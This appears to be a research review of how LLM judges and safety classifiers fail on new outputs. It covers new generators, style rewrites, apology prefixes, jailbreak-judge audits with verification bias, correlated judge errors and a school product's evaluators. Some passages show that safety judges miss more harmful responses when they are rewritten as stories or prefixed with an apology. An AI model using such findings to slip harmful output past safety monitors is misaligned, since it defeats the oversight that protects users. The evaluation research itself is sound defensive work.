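The last two columns of the table show the effect of new questions when the generators stay the same. Mistral Small, trained on strong answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to its training questions and 71.1% on new questions. The new questions weren't harder, since the untrained model scored 37.7% and 38.0% on the same two sets.

Accuracy was lower on new questions in 17 of 18 maths comparisons, by about 5 points on average. Outdated training answers lowered accuracy by about as much, even though the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The judges probably learned the solutions to some training problems, which helped them recognise right answers without checking the reasoning.

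*SORRY-Bench* uses the same requests in training and testing, and a split like that would hide this loss. To measure the loss, a developer has to test on questions that don't appear in training.

### Answers that are closer in quality

A prompted judge has no training answers that can go out of date, but its job can still get harder if newer generators produce more similar answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* with 650 questions and six answers to each. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

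Thirteen prompted judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair conflicted.

| Judge | Easy set: six generators | Hard set: one generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

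All thirteen judges were much less consistent on the hard set. People were too, but their figures aren't directly comparable with the judges' because different people judged the two orders, and they judged only 50 questions from each set.

Feng and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with answers from Qwen3 235B, a model of similar ability. The rate of conflicting verdicts barely changed, going from 38.8% to 38.6%. This suggests that how close the answers are in quality matters more than which model wrote them, though they tried only one replacement. The result also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when the two models were evenly matched.

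A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues report that consistent judges tended to be accurate on 599 questions with known labels, but ranking judges by consistency can't reveal a bias that affects both answer orders equally.

Five of six fine-tuned judges gave fewer conflicting verdicts on the hard set than the models they came from. The best of them, Skywork-Critic 8B, cut the rate from 57.3% to 44.0%, still well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0%. Feng and colleagues found that prompted judges gave about 16% fewer conflicting verdicts when they wrote their criteria once for each question and reused them for every pair.

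### A new form of verdict

Huang and colleagues took four fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, and ran each on the others' tests. In the JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J tests, the judge decides which of two answers is better, while in the Prometheus test it grades a single answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the pairwise tests and the correlation between the judge's grades and the reference grades for the Prometheus test.

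| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source of the test labels* | GPT-4 | People | People | GPT-4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing between answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | |
| Prometheus 13B, grading each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
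| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Prometheus did by far the worst when it had to choose between two answers, a task its training hadn't covered. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, its score on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Much of its poor performance therefore came from the unfamiliar format, and a developer can avoid that part by using a judge in the format it was trained on.

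Auto-J performed best on unfamiliar tests. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test and GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests. Auto-J is larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM, and its training data include several kinds of human preference. Either could explain its results.

The two tests with human labels give the fairest comparison with GPT-4, which led the best fine-tuned judge on them by only 3.6 and 3.3 points. The labels in the other two tests came from an earlier version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 reproduced only 84.2% of the JudgeLM labels. Prometheus predicted the earlier version's grades better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.74, because it had trained on such grades.

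The gap was wider on two-turn conversations. On human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, the four fine-tuned judges were right 48.7% to 55.2% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 66.9% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found that DeBERTa, a small encoder, nearly matched Vicuna 7B when both were trained on JudgeLM's data. They then repeated the comparison with the other three judges' data. On the PandaLM test, DeBERTa's accuracy was 72.3% and Vicuna's was 72.4%, though DeBERTa's F1 was 9 points lower. On the Prometheus test, DeBERTa's correlation was slightly higher than Vicuna's.

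The exception was the Auto-J test, where the encoder scored 31.7% and Vicuna 47.6%. The encoder could read only 512 word pieces, and many of the Auto-J items are probably longer than that. Huang and colleagues didn't run the encoder on the other judges' tests, so we can't tell from its good results on familiar data whether it would handle new formats as well as a larger judge.

### Polished wrong answers

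Huang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is more polished, for instance because it is more fluent or longer.

On these four parts, the fine-tuned judges were right 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 was right 64.2% to 76.6% of the time. On the fifth part, which has ordinary pairs, the fine-tuned judges were right 53% to 70% of the time and GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time.

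A score well below 50% means that a judge systematically picks the polished answer. Good answers in ordinary training data are often well written too, so a judge can learn to reward the writing and still score well on a test from the same source. The mistake shows up only when the better-written answer is not the correct one, which might happen more often as generators become more fluent.

### A new definition

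Fine-tuned judges can lose the ability to follow a new definition in their prompt. Huang and colleagues tested Auto-J, a fine-tuned judge, with prompts that asked about one quality at a time. When they replaced its original general prompt with a specific one, its score went from 87.7% to 87.4% on toxic chat messages and from 59.6% to 58.3% on invented facts in answers to questions. GPT-4 scored 94.5% on toxic chat messages and 72.5% on invented facts. The specific prompt did help Auto-J on a safety test, raising its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

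Recent prompted judges do respond to changes in a policy's strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 judge from records of AI agents' actions whether the agents had broken a safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

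Rewording the policy also changed some of the judges' verdicts, even though three people had checked that the meaning stayed the same. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four models, the rewrite that moved the exceptions to the front changed the most verdicts.

In Weng and colleagues' own figures, real changes had a much larger effect than cosmetic ones, although they describe the reactions to both as similar in strength. The 9.1% is probably higher than developers would see on ordinary records, because half of the items the researchers used from their main benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. Rewording had no effect on the larger GPT-5.6-sol beyond its normal variation.

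*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a more drastic change and found a worse result. It took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the criterion by which a model had to judge each response. Every verdict should then have reversed, but this happened for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote them and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. Even so, a developer can easily run this test on a few dozen outputs before relying on a new prompt.

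### A new style

An experiment that isolates the effect of style has to change the writing without changing how harmful it is. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time.

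Four fine-tuned safety judges scored all the versions. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* judge (Llama 2 13B) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The *HarmBench* judge missed 12 more harmful responses when they were written as stories, which raised its miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 responses. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which could be due to chance. Llama Guard's misses did not increase, but its false alarms on the 50 harmless responses rose from 6 to 9.

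The *HarmBench* judge also had fewer false alarms on stories, 7 instead of 11, so it had become more likely to label any response harmless. The share of responses it flagged fell from 55% to 39%, although the true rate was 50% throughout. This judge would make a chatbot that answers in a more narrative style look safer than it is.

Lists raised accuracy by only one or two points for all four judges, but stories caused trouble for some of them, so a single robustness figure for "style" would hide the problem. All four judges are fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why only some had trouble with stories. Their training data probably matters a great deal.

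### Apologies in front of the same answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran a similar experiment on 11 prompted judges from 2023 and 2024. They put an apology like "I'm sorry, I cannot respond to this" in front of a response and left the response itself unchanged. The judge then had to say which version was safer, or that they were equally safe.

The right answer was a tie, but most judges favoured the apologetic version. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 points out of 100, and GPT-4o's was 83. Command R preferred the other version by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus nearly always correctly judged it a tie.

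This test exaggerates the problem for ordinary use because the two versions differ only in the apology. In a second test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses and had the judges compare them with another model's. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 13 with GPT-4o, but by only 1 point with Mistral Large or Command R Plus.

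Even a shift of 13 points is enough to reverse many rankings. It would also favour models that apologise and then comply, and a safety judge has to read past the first sentence to catch those responses. How to label such responses is open to some argument, since Reuter and Schulze counted a response as a refusal if it disavowed an answer and then gave it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assumed that the apology made no difference to safety, whereas Eiras and colleagues had people relabel the changed responses.

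In the second test, making responses longer without changing their meaning mattered less than the apology. It moved win rates by at most about 2 points, so these judges did not show the strong preference for long answers that they are known for. The order of the responses mattered more than the apology for some judges, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

Judges that agreed more often with human labels weren't necessarily more resistant to these changes. If most safe responses in a validation sample contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree well with people, so a high score on that sample doesn't show that a judge recognises safe content.

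### Layout and paraphrase

There is less evidence on newer prompted judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on paraphrased responses and on responses with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. They conclude that layout changes reduce the judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing does.

The results don't support such a general claim. The table gives the four judges' average accuracy, including their accuracy on exact copies of the original responses.

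| Test material | Exact copies | Three layout changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* (harmful requests) | 68% | 62%, 55%, 50% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (security risks) | 83% | 73%, 83%, 80% | 58% |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 38% | 35%, 53%, 40% | 60% |

Layout changes lowered the judges' accuracy on HarmBench, but paraphrasing lowered it far more on FORTRESS. On the essays, the judges scored higher on paraphrases than on exact copies, which paraphrasing itself is unlikely to explain. Most tests had only about ten items, so one changed verdict moves a judge's score by around 10 points, and much of this pattern could be noise.

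The accuracy on exact copies shows how much error there is before the outputs are changed. Without that column, the 50% for one of the layout changes on *HarmBench* would look like a drop from nearly 100%. Anyone testing a judge's robustness should always run the unchanged outputs too.

### Why a reference answer can help a judge transfer

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' encoder, which checks answers against a reference, usually lost less than a point on answers from model families it hadn't seen in training. Singh and colleagues' judges, which had no reference, gained about four points on average when they were trained on answers from the same models they were tested on. The two experiments use different models and scoring rules, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but there is good reason to expect unfamiliar models to cause less trouble for a judge that has a reference.

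When the judge has a reference answer, it mostly has to check whether the model's answer matches it, as "three quarters" matches "0.75". The rule for matching is the same for every problem and generator, so a classifier that has learned it can apply it to new answers. The generator can become much better at maths without making the comparison harder.

Without a reference, the correct label depends on a solution that the judge has to work out or remember. Training can then teach it shortcuts. It may memorise the solutions to the training problems, which doesn't help with new ones. It may also learn signs that are typical of the training generators' wrong answers, such as a calculation that breaks off halfway. These signs become less useful when a better generator makes subtler mistakes.

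The losses on new questions and new generators fit this explanation but don't prove it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to train the same judge on the same answers with and without a reference, then compare the losses on new generators.

A reference also helps less when many answers are good. Machine translation is an early example, because researchers in that field have long used trained metrics such as COMET, an encoder that typically compares a translation with the source text and a human reference translation. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected expert error annotations for biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. On these translations, the performance of metrics trained on human quality ratings from other domains dropped considerably relative to both metrics that count matching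 words or characters and pretrained metrics that weren't trained on such ratings.

The reference translation didn't prevent this, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and the metric has to weigh each difference from the reference. Replacing a word with a near-synonym may be harmless in a news story but serious in the name of a drug. Judging open-ended chatbot answers poses the same difficulty, so developers shouldn't expect a reference answer to make such a judge transfer as well as one that checks maths results.

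## Human-labelled audits of judges on new outputs

In an audit, researchers take judges that others have released, collect outputs the judges weren't built on, and have people label them. This measures how much the judges err, as long as the judges' verdicts don't affect which outputs people label. A controlled experiment can show which change harms a judge, but an audit rarely can, because topic, generator and style usually change together in real use.

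### Detectors trained on social media

An early audit, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), used messages to a chatbot instead of the chatbot's replies. It collected 10,166 messages that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, about 7% of them toxic. Perspective API caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages and OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%, although most of their flags were correct. Lin and colleagues explain that people post hostile views openly on social media but express them through ordinary-looking questions and instructions when they write to a chatbot.

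To save work, Lin and colleagues counted all messages in their first batch with very low Perspective API scores as non-toxic, without labelling them. A trial suggested that this would miss 1 toxic message in 48. The shortcut can only have made Perspective API look more accurate, since Perspective API had also missed any toxic message lost this way.

The training data mattered more than the type of model. A RoBERTa encoder reached an F1 of 0.43 on *ToxicChat* when trained on six older datasets combined, and 0.72 on one half of *ToxicChat* when trained on the other half.

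### Hate speech from six generators

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on text written by language models. They asked six generators for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, with and without prompts designed to get around refusals. Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 outputs, and a third settled disagreements. Removing the refusals left 7,838 outputs, of which 3,641 were hateful.

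Shen and colleagues scored eight trained detectors by macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless outputs. The best were TweetHate, an encoder trained on tweets, at 0.864, and OpenAI's moderation service, at 0.852. In a replication, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini as a prompted judge on the same 7,838 outputs. The table gives the results by generator. The alpha column shows how closely the human labellers agreed with each other.

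| Generator | Human alpha | Perspective API, F1 | OpenAI moderation, F1 | TweetHate, F1 | GPT-5-mini, disagreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 | 16.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.93 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 7.0% |
| Baichuan2 | 0.91 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 | about 9% (from the totals) |
| Dolly2 | 0.71 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 | 16.5% |
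| OPT | 0.61 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 28.9% |

All eight detectors did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, by 2 to 26 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose accuracy on newer models. That conclusion rests on one pair of generators, and the detectors also had difficulty with OPT, the oldest of the six. People often disagreed about OPT's outputs, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. They hardly ever disagreed about GPT-4's outputs, so the errors there come from the detectors.

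Most of these errors were false alarms. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless outputs, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective API's specificity fell from 0.815 on GPT-3.5's outputs to 0.463 on GPT-4's. By calculation from the published scores, it still caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful outputs, but it must have flagged about 67% of all GPT-4's outputs, when people found only 31% hateful. For GPT-3.5, it flagged a share within one percentage point of the 72% that people found hateful. Someone comparing the two models with Perspective API would have thought them about equally hateful.

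In *ToxicChat*, the same service missed nearly all the toxic content. Part of the contrast comes from the threshold. Lin and colleagues used 0.7, while Becker and colleagues found 0.356 in *HateBench*'s code for a related experiment. The texts and definitions also differ, so error rates measured in one audit would not help correct the other's results.

Machine-written text is not always harder to classify than human text. All eight detectors scored higher on the machine-written text in *HateBench* than on posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, though those posts came from another dataset with its own labels.

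GPT-5-mini, a prompted judge, roughly tied with TweetHate, the best trained detector. Becker and colleagues report an F1 of 0.865 for GPT-5-mini and 0.864 for TweetHate, but the GPT-5-mini figure covers only hateful outputs. Macro-averaging the published counts gives it about 0.867, which is still roughly level with TweetHate. GPT-5-mini was not fitted to older outputs from a particular generator, but its rate of disagreement with people ranged from 6% to 29%. It wrongly flagged 748 harmless outputs and missed 299 hateful ones. Its F1 was 0.959 for outputs about Christians and 0.754 for outputs about Asian people.

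### When the judge writes the labels

Becker and colleagues then built a new dataset of 16,524 outputs from nine generators, the original six plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral 7B. They couldn't label that many by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini and had people label only the 124 outputs for which it gave no valid answer. They then scored the trained detectors against GPT-5-mini's labels.

Testing detectors against GPT-5-mini's labels is circular, as were the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which used labels from GPT-4. A detector scores higher when it repeats GPT-5-mini's mistakes, and nobody can use the dataset to test GPT-5-mini itself.

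The choice of labels appears to have affected the ranking. When Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on the original human labels, TweetHate came first with an F1 of 0.844, just ahead of OpenAI's newer omni-moderation service. On GPT-5-mini's labels, omni-moderation came first on every measure. They think this is probably because both the detector and the labels come from OpenAI's models.

People also checked 900 of the new labels, 100 per generator. GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs 91.3% of the time on whether a text was hateful or harmless, so a detector that agreed perfectly with people would score only about 91% on this dataset. Many of the gaps between detectors' scores are smaller than the remaining 9 points.

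Some findings about the generators are doubtful for the same reason. OPT is the same model in both datasets, but its count of hateful outputs rose from 310 under human labels to 742 under GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 36 of the 100 OPT outputs in the hand-checked sample, mostly by calling harmless ones hateful. At that rate, it would add roughly 350 or more false hate labels across OPT's 1,836 outputs, which could explain most of the increase.

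The check found no mistakes in GPT-5-mini's labels for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Both models refused about 83% of the time and, by GPT-5-mini's labels, wrote nothing hateful. The check therefore covered only easy cases and isn't good evidence that GPT-5-mini can judge recent models.

### Two audits of harmful compliance

Two audits from 2026 tested judges on responses to jailbreaks and got opposite results.

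*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 responses from four older generators, including Vicuna 13B and GPT-4. Three people had labelled each response. JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of responses, compared with 89.5% for the *StrongREJECT* rubric and 88.3% for the fine-tuned *HarmBench* judge. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. All the prompted judges used the same Qwen model, so differences between them come from their methods.

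*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four released safety judges, including the same *HarmBench* judge and Llama Guard 3. The responses came from four open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, that were given 100 harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and others went through automated methods that vary or refine a prompt until a version succeeds. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The *HarmBench* judge scored as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and as high as 58% on Gemma 27B's.

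Changing the threshold didn't help. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's responses.

The paper's numbers need some checking before use. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the labels and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The balanced test set confirms this, because its 2,746 responses, 1,373 of each kind, are about as many as 1,437 harmful responses would allow. The introduction gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers, also add up to 6,642. The text gives the judges' average accuracy as 57%, while a figure caption gives 53%.

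These slips don't explain the clash with Mu's results, and neither does the small share of harmful responses or the lack of easy refusals. Mu's second dataset has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak. Its builders had removed the refusals, and 73 responses (22%) were harmful. Across all 330 responses, JADES agreed with people on 95.2% and the *StrongREJECT* rubric on 93.0%. These figures are well above chance, though labelling every response harmless would have scored 78%.

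Each of Mu's two datasets came from the builders of one of the six judges, so it may share their idea of what counts as a successful jailbreak. However, JADES came first on both datasets, including the one made by the builders of a rival judge.

### How selecting flagged outputs lowers accuracy

The most likely explanation is how *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected responses for labelling. It ran the fine-tuned *StrongREJECT* judge on every response, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. Most attempts fail, and one of the methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling all the refusals would have used up the budget. But the flagged responses include every harmless response that *StrongREJECT* wrongly flagged, and other judges are likely to wrongly flag these too.

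In an invented example, a model gives 10,300 responses, 300 of which are harmful. A filter judge and a tested judge each classify 90% of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. The two judges mostly raise false alarms on the same responses.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 300 | 10,000 |
| Tested judge is right on | 270 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Responses the filter judge flags | 270 | 1,000 |
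| Tested judge is right on, among these | 250 (93%) | 200 (20%) |

Human labellers find 21% of the 1,270 flagged responses harmful. The researchers then build a balanced test from all 270 harmful responses and a random 270 of the harmless ones. The tested judge correctly classifies 250 of the harmful responses and about 54 of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 56%, compared with 90% over all 10,300 responses. Harmless responses that both judges flag make up 8% of all the responses but 40% of the balanced test.

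Selection does this only if the judges share mistakes. If the tested judge's errors were independent of the filter judge's, the tested judge would still be right on 900 of the 1,000 harmless responses and have 90% accuracy on the balanced test. A result near chance on flagged responses is therefore good evidence that the judges share false alarms, but not that they are guessing on responses in general.

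Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that in prostate cancer screening, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in the others. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive cases makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. The same happens to the tested judge in the example, which appears to have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 20%. The area under the ROC curve also falls, because safety judges give high scores to most of the harmless responses left in the test.

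The size of the effect in the real audit is unknown because nobody labelled the responses that *StrongREJECT* passed. Those responses may also have been hard to judge for other reasons. Jailbreaks often produce strange text, and Eiras and colleagues found that a change of style alone made the *HarmBench* judge miss more harmful responses. That judge also tends to raise false alarms. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.974 but a precision of 0.835 on the judge's own validation set.

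The audit's result is still useful to anyone who plans to check one safety judge's flags with another, because the second judge was almost no help on flagged responses.

### What the flagged outputs show about precision

Precision concerns only flagged outputs, so it can be measured by labelling only those. Human labellers found that 22% of the flagged *StrongREJECT* responses they labelled were harmful. The exact figure depends on the mix of methods and generators, because the researchers labelled at least 105 responses for every combination. Even an accurate judge can have low precision when few responses are harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that *StrongREJECT* is a bad judge. In the invented example, a filter judge that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 21%.

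Low precision matters a great deal in scoring jailbreaks because researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it. Suppose a model always refuses and a judge wrongly flags 1 refusal in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the judge will wrongly flag about ten refusals, and the request will almost certainly count as broken. A method that makes more attempts can therefore look stronger without ever getting a harmful answer.

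*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the method that relies on repeated sampling had the highest raw success rate and the lowest corrected one. For the share of harmful responses, the arithmetic is

$$f \times \text{precision} = \pi \times Se$$

where $f$ is the flagged rate, $\pi$ the true rate and $Se$ the sensitivity. The correction removes the false alarms but does nothing about the harmful responses the judge misses, so it gives a lower bound on the true rate.

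The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before calling the request broken. At 22% precision, five flags would give a 71% chance that at least one is correct if they were independent, but flags on the same request rarely are. If a judge misreads a type of request, all five flags could be wrong for the same reason, so a person should read the flagged responses.

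### Judges that agree and are wrong

The four safety judges often made the same mistakes. Three of them had accuracies of 17%, 23% and 30% on the responses that the other three judges each time all got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% on the whole balanced test. For several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relation to the human ratings.

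The researchers offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. They picked those requests using the same human labels, so accuracy on new outputs would probably be lower. Dropping the hard requests also changes what the benchmark covers.

Shared errors aren't peculiar to small safety judges or to jailbreaks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, their votes contain about as much information as

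$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges amount to 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone.

Using judges from different companies didn't reduce shared errors in this test. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% as a group of three.

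A different kind of judge may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with cheaper decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Judges can also share a tendency to be too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), prompted judges checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges reject a piece of feedback worked better than a majority vote, but voting can't correct an error that almost every judge makes. A correction based on a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%, half that of the best voting method.

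### Other ways of choosing outputs

Some researchers label mainly the outputs on which judges disagree. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes such an audit, in which two of its researchers labelled 240 responses. Of the 132 that were clearly safe or clearly harmful, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 and Llama Guard on 102.

This choice also distorts measured accuracy. When two yes-or-no judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those outputs is always 50%, however accurate they are on other outputs. The sample also contains too few errors that both judges make, while the opposite happens when researchers label only flagged outputs. The researchers warn that the proportions in their sample aren't estimates of how often jailbreaks succeed. Such a sample is good for finding where a definition is unclear, and 108 of the 240 responses were ambiguous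 or only partly harmful.

In *MultiBreak* (2026), people checked two judges on a sample of responses from five generators. Llama Guard marked many harmless responses as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did so far less often but had a lower kappa.

Audit figures are easier to interpret when outputs are labelled regardless of the judge's verdict. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the safety of an assistant's responses to the same tasks with and without memories of earlier work. A person labelled 855 responses of each kind, including both flagged and unflagged ones.

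| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human labels | 95% | 87% |
| False alarms | 35 | 112 |
| Misses | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe, according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe, according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |

Memory increased the rate of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points. The judge's results showed a 20-point increase because responses with memory also triggered three times as many false alarms. The judge's 87% agreement with the human labels would look respectable in most papers, but its estimate of the main effect was nearly twice the true size.

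## What happens to judges in continuing use

An audit tests a judge once, but teams often use a judge for months or years, during which the outputs change and sometimes the judge does too. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of such continuing use. It describes the 21 prompted judges that check responses from MagicSchool's AI tools for schools, which handle millions of messages a month from teachers and students.

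### MagicSchool's false alarms

Each judge, which MagicSchool calls an evaluator, checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a false factual claim. It returns a pass or a fail with a written reason. The evaluators don't block messages. Analysts read the fails later and decide whether the product needs changing.

Over six months, MagicSchool's evaluators failed 140,000 responses in 2.5 million checks. A second model re-examined all 140,000 and didn't confirm the problem in 94% of them. The second model makes mistakes too, but the analysts were clearly spending much of their time on false alarms.

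Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. For 16 of the evaluators, they ran the same judge three to five times on a response and raised an alert only if the response failed every run. The program stopped as soon as the response passed a run, so checking most responses still took about as much computation as a single run.

They also picked a model for each evaluator. They kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12 of them, mostly those for tone, teaching and writing. They switched eight to GPT-5.4, including the checks for mathematical errors and cut-off responses, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 for one.

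The third change made most of the instructions more lenient. Depending on the evaluator, a response now fails only if the problem is unambiguous, if it dominates the response, or if the response as a whole shows it. Under the old instructions for excessive praise, a response failed if it had three praising phrases close together. Now it fails only if it has at least five, and the praise is obvious on a first reading and crowds out the teaching.

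Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases, each with a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from all 21 evaluators | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that the audit confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Responses with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

Most flags were false alarms because real failures were rare. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on this set, and the audits confirmed at most a few dozen failures. On average, the old evaluators flagged 7.7% of the responses they checked. Two evaluators, one for shallow answers and one for AI-style writing, produced 61% of those flags.

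When Rohlfs and colleagues ran three safety-critical evaluators three times instead of once, with the instructions unchanged, flags fell by only about 40%. If false alarms were independent and each run had a 2% chance of one, three in a row would happen once in 125,000 responses. But the model was mostly making the same mistake each time. Judging from their logs, the new instructions probably accounted for most of the improvement in the full set of changes, though the researchers never tested the three changes separately.

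### What MagicSchool's figures measure

The rise in precision is too large to be explained by differences between the audits, but the exact figures are uncertain. The responses were the same before and after, so the number of real failures can't have changed, yet confirmed flags rose from 24 to 43. Better judges may have found more of the failures. The audits also differed, since fixed rules settled many of the old flags while people checked every new one. Even if the old flags had included 43 real failures, their precision would have been only 1.1%.

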